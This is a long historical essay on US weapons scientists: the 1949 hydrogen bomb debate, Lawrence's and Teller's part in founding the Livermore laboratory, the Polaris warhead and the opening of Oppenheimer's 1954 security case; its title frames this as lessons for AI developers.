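# Weapons scientists who gained influence by serving US nuclear aims, and what their careers suggest for AI developers

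## The scientists, the institutions and the 1949 hydrogen bomb debate

The United States built its first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a wartime army programme that depended on academic physicists. Most of them returned to their universities in 1945 and 1946, but the government still needed their advice on which new weapons might work, how many to build and whether to stop testing them. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the mathematician John von Neumann were expansion advisers, meaning that they generally advised the government to build, test or deploy more weapons. Restraint advisers, of whom J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known, at times advised limits while working inside the same advisory system. In the 1950s Teller and Lawrence gained a new weapons laboratory, while Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, the official permission to see secret information, and could no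 longer advise on weapons. These outcomes raise the question of whether lasting insider influence went to the scientists who asked for more weapons.

Insider influence can be measured by office, access, resources and decisions changed. Office means a formal post, such as a seat on a commission or advisory committee. Access means meetings with the people who decide. Resources are laboratories, budgets and staff. A decision counts as changed if it would have come out differently, or at a different time, without the scientist's advice. This last measure matters most, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires judging what the government would have done anyway. A scientist can score high on one measure and low on another, as happened in the first big dispute, over the hydrogen bomb.

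### Fission and fusion weapons

An atomic bomb works by fission. Neutrons split the nuclei of a heavy element, uranium-235 or plutonium, and each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb, which the physicists of 1949 called the Super, uses fusion, in which light nuclei join. They planned to fuel it with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in five thousand of the ordinary gas and is cheap to separate but hard to ignite. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, put the necessary temperature at about 400 million degrees, which is more than an exploding fission bomb reaches. They therefore planned to ignite the fuel in steps. A fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, and the mixture would ignite the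 pure deuterium.

The Super would need tritium, so building it depended on production capacity as well as physics. Reactors produce tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons, and neutrons used to make tritium cannot make plutonium for fission bombs. Half of any tritium stock also decays in a little over twelve years. A serious programme would probably need new reactors.

Once designers could ignite the Super, there was no inherent limit to its power, because they could keep adding deuterium. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs but damage only 20 to 100 times the area. These ranges are consistent, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. 100^(2/3) is about 22, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100. Several medium-sized bombs therefore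 destroy a larger area than one giant bomb of the same total energy, which became important once people asked what the Super was for.

### Who could decide what

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the US nuclear programme under civilian control. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five commissioners appointed by the president, took over from the army in 1947. It owned all fissionable material and ran the laboratories and plants through contractors. In his 1949 memorandum to President Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the AEC's first chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote that the commissioners ordinarily decided themselves whether to develop a new type of weapon, after consulting the Department of Defense. They referred the decision on the hydrogen bomb to Truman because they thought its implications too large. The Joint Chiefs of Staff decided how many bombs the armed forces needed,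 and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson refused to let the AEC, as the "producer" of weapons, take part.

The same Act set up the General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine civilians whom the president named to advise the AEC on scientific and technical matters. The encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* notes that the commissioners did not have to follow the GAC's advice. In practice they often did. *Atomic Shield*, the official AEC history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, says the GAC had reversed a Commission decision before the Super came up. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee.

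The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had members from both houses of Congress. It could not order a weapon, but it could hold hearings and press the president, and the AEC had a legal duty to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, believed that the country could never have enough atomic bombs. He wrote this to Secretary Johnson in July 1949, before the Soviet Union had any.

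### From the Soviet test to the GAC meeting

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman (1949) announced it on 23 September. Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at the University of Chicago who had pursued the idea of a fusion bomb for years, telephoned Oppenheimer to ask what he could do. Teller recalled that Oppenheimer told him to keep his shirt on.

William Borden and Lewis Strauss, not Teller or Lawrence, wrote the first proposals for a response. On 29 September McMahon read the Joint Committee a report by Borden, its staff director, who wanted a concerted effort to build a thermonuclear weapon carried by a nuclear-powered aircraft. The next day Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners and later its chairman, drafted a memorandum in which he argued that the United States had lost its absolute lead and could regain it only by a "quantum jump" such as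 the Super. He sent it to Lilienthal on 5 October, and over lunch he made his case to Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super but wanted the question brought to the White House quickly.

Lawrence became involved a day after that lunch. He had invented the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and headed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Wendell Latimer, a chemist there, partly persuaded him that the Soviets would try to jump straight to a thermonuclear weapon, and that evening Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez left for Los Alamos to see Teller. The state of the work can hardly have encouraged them. The calculations could not begin until von Neumann, who divided his time between Los Alamos and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had finished building a computer,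 and the first test of the principle was not due until 1951. But in a hotel in Albuquerque, Teller told the visitors about a new type of reactor that they could ask for immediately, which would use heavy water and could make tritium in quantity.

Between 8 and 10 October the two men took this request to the AEC's staff, the Pentagon's deputy for atomic energy, each AEC commissioner and, over lunch, McMahon. Lilienthal found their enthusiasm distasteful. Lawrence then asked General Kenneth Nichols to help start a formal requirement for the weapon among the Joint Chiefs. Lawrence held no advisory post that entitled him to do any of this. The American Institute of Physics' *Ernest Lawrence in the Cold War* attributes his influence to his reputation and his friendships with officers, congressmen and AEC members. It records that he sometimes bypassed the AEC and went straight to the Joint Committee,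 and that he had earlier opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Opinion among the physicists was less fixed than the later quarrel suggests. Isidor Rabi, a GAC member who would succeed Oppenheimer as its chairman, received Lawrence and Alvarez warmly in New York and seemed pleased by their interest in the Super. Hans Bethe, the theorist Teller most wanted for the project, was leaning towards joining on 21 October. He declined within days, having concluded that even the victors of a war with such weapons would be left with a world not worth preserving. Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, a fellow GAC member, that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. He doubted that it would work, or that it could reach a target "except by ox cart". He worried that "two experienced promoters", Lawrence and Teller, had changed opinion, most of all in the Joint Committee and among the Joint Chiefs, who now saw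 the Super as the answer to the Soviet bomb.

### The GAC report of 30 October 1949

Eight of the nine members of Oppenheimer's committee met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. Their report urged restraint on the Super, but its first part called for expanding other weapons work, which complicates any simple division between scientists who wanted more and scientists who wanted less. The members asked for studies of additional plants for fissionable material and said that cost alone should not rule a project out. They wanted more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also recommended a reactor to produce free neutrons, close to what Lawrence had been asking for, though they gave the design to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, and the majority insisted that the reactor was not a step towards the Super.

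The members thought that only a real test could show whether a design for the Super worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Still, they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of success within five years. Despite these odds, they refused to endorse a high-priority programme. All eight hoped that the world could avoid the bomb and thought an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment.

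The members disagreed about how far the refusal should go. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the country should never produce a Super. They wrote that its only point would be to devastate a vast area with one bomb, so it might become "a weapon of genocide". In answer to the objection that the Soviets might build one, they argued that American work would not deter them, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for reprisal if the Soviets used it. Rabi and Enrico Fermi used stronger moral language in a minority annex, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their conclusion was more conditional. They proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge against it, and argued that a foreign test would probably be detectable even without inspectors. They did not say what the United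 States should do if the Soviets refused, but Hewlett and Duncan presume that the two would then have reluctantly supported development.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he would need good arguments before he could recommend against proceeding. Nobody has established whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the others.

The main dispute was over whether a Soviet monopoly of the Super would matter. The majority thought it would not. The Joint Chiefs said such a monopoly "would be intolerable", and McMahon told Truman in a 5,000-word letter that it made catastrophe all but certain. McMahon also attacked the moral argument, because he saw no moral difference between one great explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage or more. The sceptics had a good answer on military value. Paul Fine of the AEC's staff calculated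 that unless the new bombs were very large, they would devastate hardly more ground than fission bombs made with the same materials and plants, and he asked whether there were enough targets for bombs of that size. The Defense representatives never produced a comparable analysis. But Fine's calculation did not address the fear of what a Soviet Super would do to American diplomacy and morale, which mattered more to the officials who advised Truman. The government declassified most of the GAC's report in 1974. Herbert York, a Berkeley physicist who had since directed a weapons laboratory, then returned to the question in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged that the GAC had been basically right.

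### Truman's decision

The AEC split three to two, and on 9 November Lilienthal and two colleagues advised Truman against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, then develop the weapon if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Truman passed the question to Lilienthal, Secretary Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. By January the debate had reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The Joint Chiefs wrote a rebuttal to the GAC, which Truman treated as confidential advice, so Oppenheimer's committee never got the chance to reply.

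On 31 January 1950 the three officials took a recommendation to the White House and left within about ten minutes. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The order was more modest than the "crash program" writers often call it. The Joint Chiefs had said they saw no need for a crash effort. Truman left the scale and pace to the AEC and the Defense Department, and he also ordered a review of national strategy. He approved preparations for quantity production only on 10 March, after the AEC had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Even then nobody knew how to build the bomb. In August 1950 Los Alamos's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that the laboratory still could not tell whether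 any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

### What the advocates caused

Much of this would have happened without Lawrence or Teller. Staff in three agencies were drafting a plan to produce more fission bombs before Truman announced the Soviet test, and he approved the plan on 19 October. Los Alamos had been studying thermonuclear reactions since the war. Borden and Strauss had written about the Super before Lawrence left Berkeley, and Strauss had his own access to the president. When Truman explained his decision to Lilienthal on 31 January, he cited Soviet behaviour and the public excitement that followed a senator's indiscreet remarks on television. Acheson cited pressure from Congress.

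The two physicists' influence is clearest in that pressure. Teller briefed members of the Joint Committee at Los Alamos in late October, and they returned enthusiastic. Lilienthal and his colleagues then gave the committee's likely action as the reason Truman had to decide early, and remarked that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". In January, committee members cited Teller's assurances that the weapon was feasible in theory.

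Their effect on the military is harder to judge. John Manley, the GAC's secretary, claimed that the generals had seen no need for a Super before 23 September, and in February 1950 the Pentagon still had no formal requirement for one. Military demand was therefore too new to have decided the matter by itself. It grew during the weeks of Lawrence's lobbying, but these were also the first weeks after the Soviet test, which would have alarmed the Joint Chiefs in any case. Most plausibly, some acceleration of thermonuclear work was coming, and the advocates brought it sooner and gave it a higher priority. The GAC helped delay it. Lilienthal reminded Acheson that if the AEC had backed the Super in November, nobody would have examined the larger issues.

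The four measures give different results for early 1950. Oppenheimer held the most important scientific office in the system, but the decision went to the side of Lawrence, who held no comparable office. Lawrence also gained resources. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, found that little more than a week after Truman's announcement the AEC approved the prototype of a giant accelerator that Lawrence wanted for making tritium and other nuclear materials. It was built at Livermore, California, where the AEC would open its second weapons laboratory in 1952 under York, Lawrence's former student. Lawrence's advocacy was not the only reason for this support, since his fame had assured him of government money for Berkeley well before 1949. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that Lawrence had probably had "in many ways more influence"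 than he had, though Oppenheimer was under hostile questioning and had reason to play down his own influence.

On the afternoon of the decision, some GAC members talked of resigning. Lilienthal urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest, and Oppenheimer remained chairman until 1952. The advisers who had urged restraint kept their posts after losing the argument, but Hewlett and Duncan saw a slower danger. In their view, the scientists had given up the protection that technical advisers enjoy by opposing the Super on more than technical grounds, and their opponents could now attack them as political actors.

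## The founding of Livermore as a second weapons laboratory, 1950 to 1960

The second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, was the largest resource that the advisers who favored expansion gained in the 1950s. Half a century later, a review of Teller's memoirs in Nuclear Engineering International repeated the view that the laboratory was his proudest achievement. In the usual account, Teller and the Air Force wanted hydrogen bombs quickly, Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC wanted to protect Los Alamos, and Teller's side won.

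Hacker thought this account was partisan and incomplete, but not wrong. Most of it came from participants and journalists, who covered only the period from early 1951 to the spring of 1952. Hacker worked from the archives, started his account in 1949, and gave Lawrence and York larger parts. In his version, the laboratory got its site from a failed accelerator and its staff from an experiment in the Pacific. If he is right, the laboratory shows Lawrence's influence at least as much as Teller's.

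### The accelerator and the Greenhouse experiment

The AEC had approved a prototype of the accelerator days after Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement. It was named the Materials Testing Accelerator, or MTA, to disguise its purpose. It would fire particles into a target to knock loose large numbers of neutrons, which would be used to make tritium. The neutrons could also turn depleted uranium, a waste product, into plutonium. This second use was attractive in 1950 because the United States knew of few large sources of uranium, all of them abroad.

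The prototype, called Mark I, was only the front end of the planned machine, yet it needed a vacuum chamber sixty feet long and sixty feet across. Existing linear accelerators were a few feet wide. Berkeley had no room for Mark I, so Lawrence took over a disused naval air station at Livermore, forty miles to the southeast. The University of California would not support the project because it was really a production plant, so Lawrence persuaded Standard Oil to form a company for the job. Construction began in June 1950.

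Mark I never ran without trouble. The AEC refused to build the full quarter-mile machine until the prototype had been shown to work, and it rejected Lawrence's proposal for a third design. Prospectors then found large uranium deposits on the Colorado plateau, and the new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina were expected to make the same materials much more cheaply. The government no longer needed the machine, and the AEC ended the programme in August 1952 despite Lawrence's reputation.

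York came to weapons work through a different project. In February 1950 he and Hugh Bradner, a colleague who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, went there to ask how Berkeley could help with the hydrogen bomb. They returned committed to an experiment in Operation Greenhouse, a series of tests at Enewetak atoll in the Pacific. One shot, George, was to show that a fission explosion could ignite fusion fuel. The Berkeley team would measure the temperature of the burning fuel from the x-rays it gave off. The explosion would destroy their detectors in a fraction of a second, so the signals had to leave the detectors before then, through thousands of feet of buried cable.

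The team assembled its equipment at Livermore, in buildings that the accelerator's contractor altered for the team. Fifty-four people from Lawrence's laboratory worked on the experiment, and all but five spent time in the Pacific. The George test device exploded on 9 May 1951 with a yield of 225 kilotons, equivalent to 225,000 tons of TNT, and the measurement succeeded completely.

By then the design it tested was out of date. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had proposed using the radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel, and all later American hydrogen bombs were based on this idea. The Berkeley group broke up within months, and most of its members went back to research. But the AEC now knew of young physicists outside Los Alamos who could do weapons work.

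### The campaign for a second laboratory

Teller thought that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and wanted a second laboratory to compete with it. In December 1951 he proposed this to Oppenheimer and the GAC, who turned him down. Their main objection was that experienced weapons physicists and fissionable material were scarce, and a new laboratory might take both from Los Alamos. According to the *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* in Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting for the AEC did not mention the discussion of a second laboratory.

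Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, disliked the GAC's negative attitude and went to see Lawrence that month. He asked whether Lawrence would lead a second weapons laboratory for six months or a year. Murray wrote in his diary that Lawrence "offered no strenuous objection". Lawrence liked the idea of building on the Greenhouse work, and he sent York, who had returned to teaching, to gather opinions.

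The people York consulted on his tour were Teller and other supporters of a second laboratory, so it was not a neutral survey. York's own ideas were modest. In January 1952 he sketched, on Hilton hotel stationery, an organisation that would start small and grow. His first formal plan had a staff of 81, who would mostly make diagnostic measurements for Los Alamos and later contribute to new designs. Teller wanted a more ambitious laboratory. Lawrence showed him around Livermore in February, and Teller did not object to leaving Chicago to work there.

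Meanwhile the Air Force was pressing the AEC for a second laboratory because its Strategic Air Command planned to destroy the Soviet Union's industry in one massive attack and wanted bombs of a megaton, a million tons of TNT, to do it. Oppenheimer had contributed to the Vista study, which concluded that smaller, battlefield atomic weapons mattered more for the defence of Europe. The physicist Tom Ramos writes in *The Second Weapons Lab* that the Air Force retaliated by cutting off Oppenheimer's access to its secret documents. The Air Force also tried to set up its own weapons laboratory near Chicago with the University of Illinois. This gave the AEC a strong reason to reconsider, because an Air Force laboratory would have ended the AEC's control of weapons design.

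Ramos also explains how Teller, a professor in Chicago, came to brief the secretary of defense in March 1952. Ramos credits David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who had worked on wartime radar with Luis Alvarez and met Lawrence through that work. Griggs brought Teller on to the Air Force's scientific board and introduced him to its chairman, General James Doolittle. Griggs and Doolittle then arranged the briefing. Teller gave it with Ernest Plesset, who had once worked under Griggs and was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute.

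The briefing led to an invitation to address a subcommittee of the National Security Council whose members included Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman. There an assistant secretary of defense said he was dissatisfied with the thermonuclear work at Los Alamos and wanted a second laboratory. Secretary of State Acheson supported him, and Dean promised to create one.

Griggs's role in this is plausible, but Ramos makes a weak case that Lawrence influenced events through him. Ramos supposes that Griggs followed thermonuclear work through Alvarez and Lawrence, but admits that he knows of no records of it. He also treats the Griggs connection as the only explanation for Teller's access, although Teller had briefed the Joint Committee in 1949 and its members had quoted him ever since. Ramos is also not a detached observer, since he was a Livermore physicist writing the history of the laboratory's weapons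 programme when Zierler (2021), in *Thomas Ramos*, interviewed him for the American Institute of Physics. Lawrence's role does not depend on the Griggs theory, because Hacker documents it independently.

### Why Oppenheimer and Dean gave way

Dean had been willing to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but he resisted a second laboratory because he worried about Los Alamos. Lawrence's proposal eased much of that worry. The AEC already owned the site, and the first staff would come from Berkeley. York later wrote that this "changed the nature of the argument", since a branch of Lawrence's laboratory would cost much less to start than a new institution at an unknown place under unknown management.

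Dean and Oppenheimer gave this as their reason when they testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954. Dean spoke of "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows" from Berkeley. Their testimony deserves some caution. Oppenheimer's accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to say that a good proposal had persuaded him rather than that the Air Force had beaten him. Dean was defending his own record as chairman.

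The AEC's actions in the spring of 1952 look like a reluctant concession. On 27 May the commissioners decided to ask the University of California only for instrumentation and component testing in support of the thermonuclear programme. The university accepted a month later. According to Ramos, Teller considered this limited role a charade to satisfy the Pentagon and threatened to quit unless the laboratory could design thermonuclear weapons. Lawrence talked him out of leaving. Dean then gave Teller what he wanted, partly to avoid antagonising Teller's admirers in the Pentagon.

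The two explanations are compatible. Pressure from Teller and the Air Force forced the AEC to act by 1952, and Lawrence's offer led it to choose Livermore and allowed it to start within months. Lawrence later estimated that the accelerator project had saved at least a year, perhaps two, in developing the weapons laboratory. If he was right, a second laboratory would probably have been founded without him, but later and possibly under the Air Force.

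Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 people, about fifty of whom were still working in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. Six days later Dean said it would be impossible for the AEC to write the laboratory a specific charter. Instead, there was an unwritten understanding that Livermore should not compete with Los Alamos for staff and scarce materials or duplicate Los Alamos designs.

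The new laboratory came too late to affect the first hydrogen bomb. Livermore was two months old when Los Alamos exploded Mike, a device that used the Teller-Ulam principle, on 1 November 1952.

### The first designs and the growth of the budget

York followed Lawrence's belief that bright young people with reasonable support would find their way without detailed goals. Ramos writes in Physics and History's *Legacies* that John von Neumann persuaded Lawrence, York and Teller that nobody could design a thermonuclear weapon without a computer. The laboratory ordered a UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, which arrived in 1953. The designers, nearly all new to the work, looked for ideas that Los Alamos had passed over.

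Livermore's first two devices, Ruth and Ray, used uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. Hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so a hydride bomb might need less of it. But slow neutrons also take longer to reach the next nucleus, so the bomb can blow itself apart before much of the uranium has split. Livermore fired Ruth in Nevada on 31 March 1953, expecting 1.5 to 3 kilotons, and Ray on 11 April, expecting 0.5 to 1 kiloton. Each yielded about 0.2 kilotons. Ruth destroyed only part of its steel tower, and a photograph of the bent remains became well known.

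Livermore's first thermonuclear design also failed. The laboratory tested it at Bikini atoll in April 1954, in a shot called Koon, and expected a yield of about a megaton. According to the General Advisory Committee's *Minutes* (1954), Teller told the committee that July that the yield had been 130 kilotons. Later lists of tests put it at 110 kilotons. After the failure, Livermore asked for another shot in the series to be cancelled.

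Los Alamos also predicted yields badly that spring, but its predictions were too low. It expected 4 to 8 megatons from the first shot of the series and got 15, because its designers had greatly underestimated lithium-7, the common form of lithium, as a fuel. The military considered a bomb that exceeded its design a success, although the fallout was enough to give a potentially lethal dose of more than 400 roentgens across 5,000 to 6,000 square miles.

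The GAC heard from both laboratories over three days in July 1954. Rabi was now its chairman, and von Neumann was a member. The members thought the Los Alamos presentation excellent. They also praised Livermore's analysis of its failed shot, which Rabi and von Neumann called a remarkable piece of diagnosis. They agreed that Livermore had very capable people but thought nobody was using them well.

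James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Telephone Laboratories, could endorse Livermore's work on small weapons but was concerned about a 10,000-megaton device that Teller had described. He wondered how much of the laboratory's effort was going into it. Another member, Walter Whitman, was shocked and said that such a weapon would contaminate the earth. Rabi thought the talk of it was an advertising stunt. He was also dissatisfied with the small weapons, and found something "very amateurish" in the way Livermore had set its objectives, because nobody there had studied how the armed forces would fight a war or what their aircraft and rockets would carry.

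Von Neumann thought the trouble came from Livermore's purpose, which amounted to doing something riskier than Los Alamos and left the staff without a real programme of their own. Rabi agreed that Livermore had no responsibility for any necessary part of the weapons programme, and he wanted the AEC to give the two laboratories different objectives. But he put more of the blame on Livermore's administration, in which several people shared authority. He wanted the AEC to insist on a full-time director because the laboratory had grown too big to run "in a haphazard way".

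Seven weeks later, on 2 September, Lawrence told the AEC that he had asked York to take the title of director. York had been doing the job from the start, so the title may have answered the GAC's complaint without changing much. Hacker reports the appointment but does not connect it with the GAC.

The failures did not slow the laboratory's growth. Two years after it opened, it had well over a thousand employees, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. This growth is consistent with the government paying for effort in a direction it wanted and not much minding early results, but also with the AEC thinking that beginners needed time. Even the GAC, which had opposed the laboratory and had good reason to object again, asked for clearer aims and better management rather than cuts. The AEC could wait because Los Alamos could produce working weapons in the meantime.

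Livermore's designs soon succeeded, with fission tests in Nevada in 1955 and thermonuclear tests in the Pacific in 1956. It shared its first weapon assignment, the warhead for the Navy's Regulus II missile, with Los Alamos. The missile never entered service, but Livermore's design was used in a bomb for carrier aircraft. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), which the laboratory published itself, concedes that Livermore was still a marginal producer of weapons in the mid-1950s.

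### Nobska and the Polaris warhead

In the summer of 1956 the Navy sponsored a study of anti-submarine warfare, Project Nobska, at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. At a session on nuclear weapons on 18 July, Teller argued that designers would soon be able to fit thermonuclear warheads inside ordinary torpedoes. He said a light one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. When someone asked whether this applied to the ballistic missile the Navy wanted for its ships, Teller replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?"

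The question mattered because the weight of a warhead largely determines the size of the missile. The Navy had been working with the Army on Jupiter, a large liquid-fuelled missile that would have been awkward and dangerous at sea. A much lighter warhead would allow a solid-fuelled missile small enough for a submarine to carry many of them. In December 1956 the Navy officially began developing such a missile, Polaris.

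Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says Teller publicly promised something well beyond what the laboratory had shown it could do. Harold Brown, who was in charge of the thermonuclear part of the warhead, was not optimistic about it. Teller did have some basis for the promise. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* records that York had told the AEC a few days earlier that a small, light hydrogen bomb was close, based on two designs that had shown promise in tests.

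One design was a small egg-shaped fission bomb, Robin, which suited the narrow nose of a missile. The other was Tuba, a spherical fusion stage inside a casing of enriched uranium. Fusion neutrons would split the uranium, and Livermore expected the extra energy to double the yield for a given weight. Splitting the uranium would also greatly increase the fallout. Livermore was developing this warhead in the same months that Teller and Lawrence were telling Eisenhower about the clean bomb, a weapon with little fallout.

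Livermore took part eagerly in the joint feasibility study that followed, while Los Alamos sent only token representation. The Navy chose Livermore in June 1957, and the formal assignment came in August. The original plan was to have the missile operational in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the secretary of defense asked for the first warheads by October 1960. Livermore delivered sixteen in July 1960, and in November the submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with them.

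Teller's advice at Nobska was probably his clearest success of the decade at changing a decision. He told the Navy that it could have a kind of weapon it had not planned for, and the Navy changed its missile programme. In 1961 it gave him and Brown its highest civilian award. In 1949, by contrast, the government had already been moving towards the hydrogen bomb before he intervened.

The warhead, the W47, had serious faults. It weighed about 600 pounds, less than half as much as most warheads of its time, according to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 3*. Livermore saved part of that weight by setting off the ordinary explosive around the fission core at only two points, where earlier designs used many. Shortly before the United States stopped testing in late 1958, Livermore tested what would happen if an accident set off the explosive at a single point. The warhead released nuclear energy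 equivalent to about 100 tons of TNT, when a safe one should have released almost none.

Los Alamos had already worried about this kind of accident. At the July 1954 briefings, its physicist Raemer Schreiber favoured a rule that an accident should produce no bigger explosion than an aircraft's normal load of conventional bombs. The W47 result far exceeded that limit. Because the moratorium on testing kept Livermore from developing and proving a safer core, the laboratory installed a mechanical safeguard instead. A neutron-absorbing wire inside the core prevented a chain reaction, and a small motor pulled the wire out when the crew armed the missile.

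In storage the wire became brittle and could break or jam, and a warhead with the wire still inside would not work. Published estimates suggest that by the mid-1960s between half and three quarters of some batches would have failed, and Livermore had to rebuild them. Many of the warheads on the most secure part of the American deterrent may therefore have been useless for several years. The Navy's only full test, on 6 May 1962, did not reveal the problem. The submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris from the stockpile, and the warhead exploded as intended about a thousand miles away. This was weak evidence that the other warheads worked, because a single test would succeed half the time even if half the stockpile were duds.

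Supporters and opponents of test bans disagreed about what such faults showed. Supporters of testing saw them as a consequence of designers being unable to test their weapons, but better inspection of stored warheads could also have found a brittle wire. The dispute continued into the 1980s, when six members of Congress asked for a study of whether past failures showed a need for nuclear tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied in its *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*.

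### What competition gained and what it cost

The Polaris warhead is the best argument for having had two laboratories, but Los Alamos was also making its bombs lighter. In July 1954 it had a 42,000-pound thermonuclear bomb in production and a 7,400-pound one due in the stockpile the following April. Both laboratories were considering devices of 3,000 to 4,000 pounds for the 1956 tests. Weapons would therefore have become lighter even without Livermore. Livermore's contribution was its willingness to promise a very light warhead before it had a finished design, and to accept the risks of building it in three years.

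Livermore's position encouraged this. In her doctoral thesis on the two-laboratory system, *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis attributes the laboratories' different strategies to military demand, congressional support for competition, the informal ban on duplication and Livermore's status as the "second lab". Because Livermore could not repeat Los Alamos's designs, it had to offer the armed forces something new to win their orders. This incentive led to both the hydride failures and the Polaris promise. Von Neumann had complained of something similar in 1954.

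Some of Livermore's work had lasting technical value. The laboratory designed the first fully underground American nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton shot called Rainier, fired in September 1957. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before After Above Ground Testing Was Banned LLNL* (2025), a list by a group that campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, credits the shot with proving that underground testing was feasible. Other projects were never put to use, including Pluto, a nuclear engine for unmanned aircraft that Livermore spent years developing. A week after the engine passed its tests in 1964, the Defense Department cancelled the project because it had no need for the engine.

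In January 1958 Bradbury complained to the AEC that the military now sent Los Alamos instructions about size, weight and yield, whereas during the war, and as late as 1952, the laboratory had told the military what bombs it could have. He feared that Los Alamos would become a factory that boasted of yearly improvements, like a car maker, when "only the fenders have been changed". A customer with two suppliers can make such demands more easily, but competition was only part of the reason. Bradbury himself had proposed in 1954 that Los Alamos should stop building interchangeable parts and design each weapon for a definite military use.

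The rivalry also became a quarrel over credit. In 1954 two journalists, James Shepley and Clay Blair, published a book on the hydrogen bomb that favoured Teller and belittled Los Alamos. Bradbury answered it in a press statement, which Los Alamos Science reprinted in 1983.

Each laboratory had the knowledge and the motive to find faults in the other's work. Washington Monthly reported that at the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and advised against building it because they wrongly believed the design was unsafe. People at Los Alamos took this as an insult. The magazine also quoted Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied both laboratories, as saying that he would go to Los Alamos to learn what was wrong with a Livermore project. Officials who could not check the physics themselves could therefore get useful, though not always reliable,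 criticism of each laboratory's work from the other.

By 1958 Livermore had 3,000 employees and a budget of $55 million. York left that March for a senior post in the Pentagon, and Teller succeeded him as director. York's new post was the start of a career in government that later led him to argue for arms control. The testing moratorium began in November, and nobody could be sure that tests would resume. The laboratory still added about a thousand people, and its budget reached $78 million by fiscal year 1961. Its growth in those years did not depend on permission to test, though its leaders were among the strongest opponents of a test ban.

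## The 1954 Oppenheimer hearing and its effect on both sides

In June 1954, while Livermore was still growing, the AEC ruled that Oppenheimer could no longer see secret information about nuclear weapons. The majority of commissioners did not decide whether his advice on the hydrogen bomb had been good, since a security clearance is a judgment about a person. An adviser who loses his clearance can no longer advise, even if his earlier advice was right.

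### How a clearance worked

The 1946 Act required the commissioners to judge the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who worked for the AEC. In April 1953 President Eisenhower added a stricter test for all federal employees. Their employment had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security", so the government could exclude a loyal person if it had doubts about him. A scientist without clearance could not read secret reports or attend meetings about them, and former colleagues could not lawfully tell him what they were working on.

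The case against Oppenheimer began on 7 November 1953, when William Borden, the former staff director of the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, which is sympathetic to Oppenheimer, quotes the FBI's view that Borden had distorted many of the facts. But the FBI still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information, which stopped his advisory work before anyone had heard his side.

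Strauss, who had become AEC chairman that summer, showed Oppenheimer a list of charges on 21 December and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. General Kenneth Nichols, whom Lawrence had lobbied in 1949, attended the meeting as the AEC's general manager. Oppenheimer refused to resign because that would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

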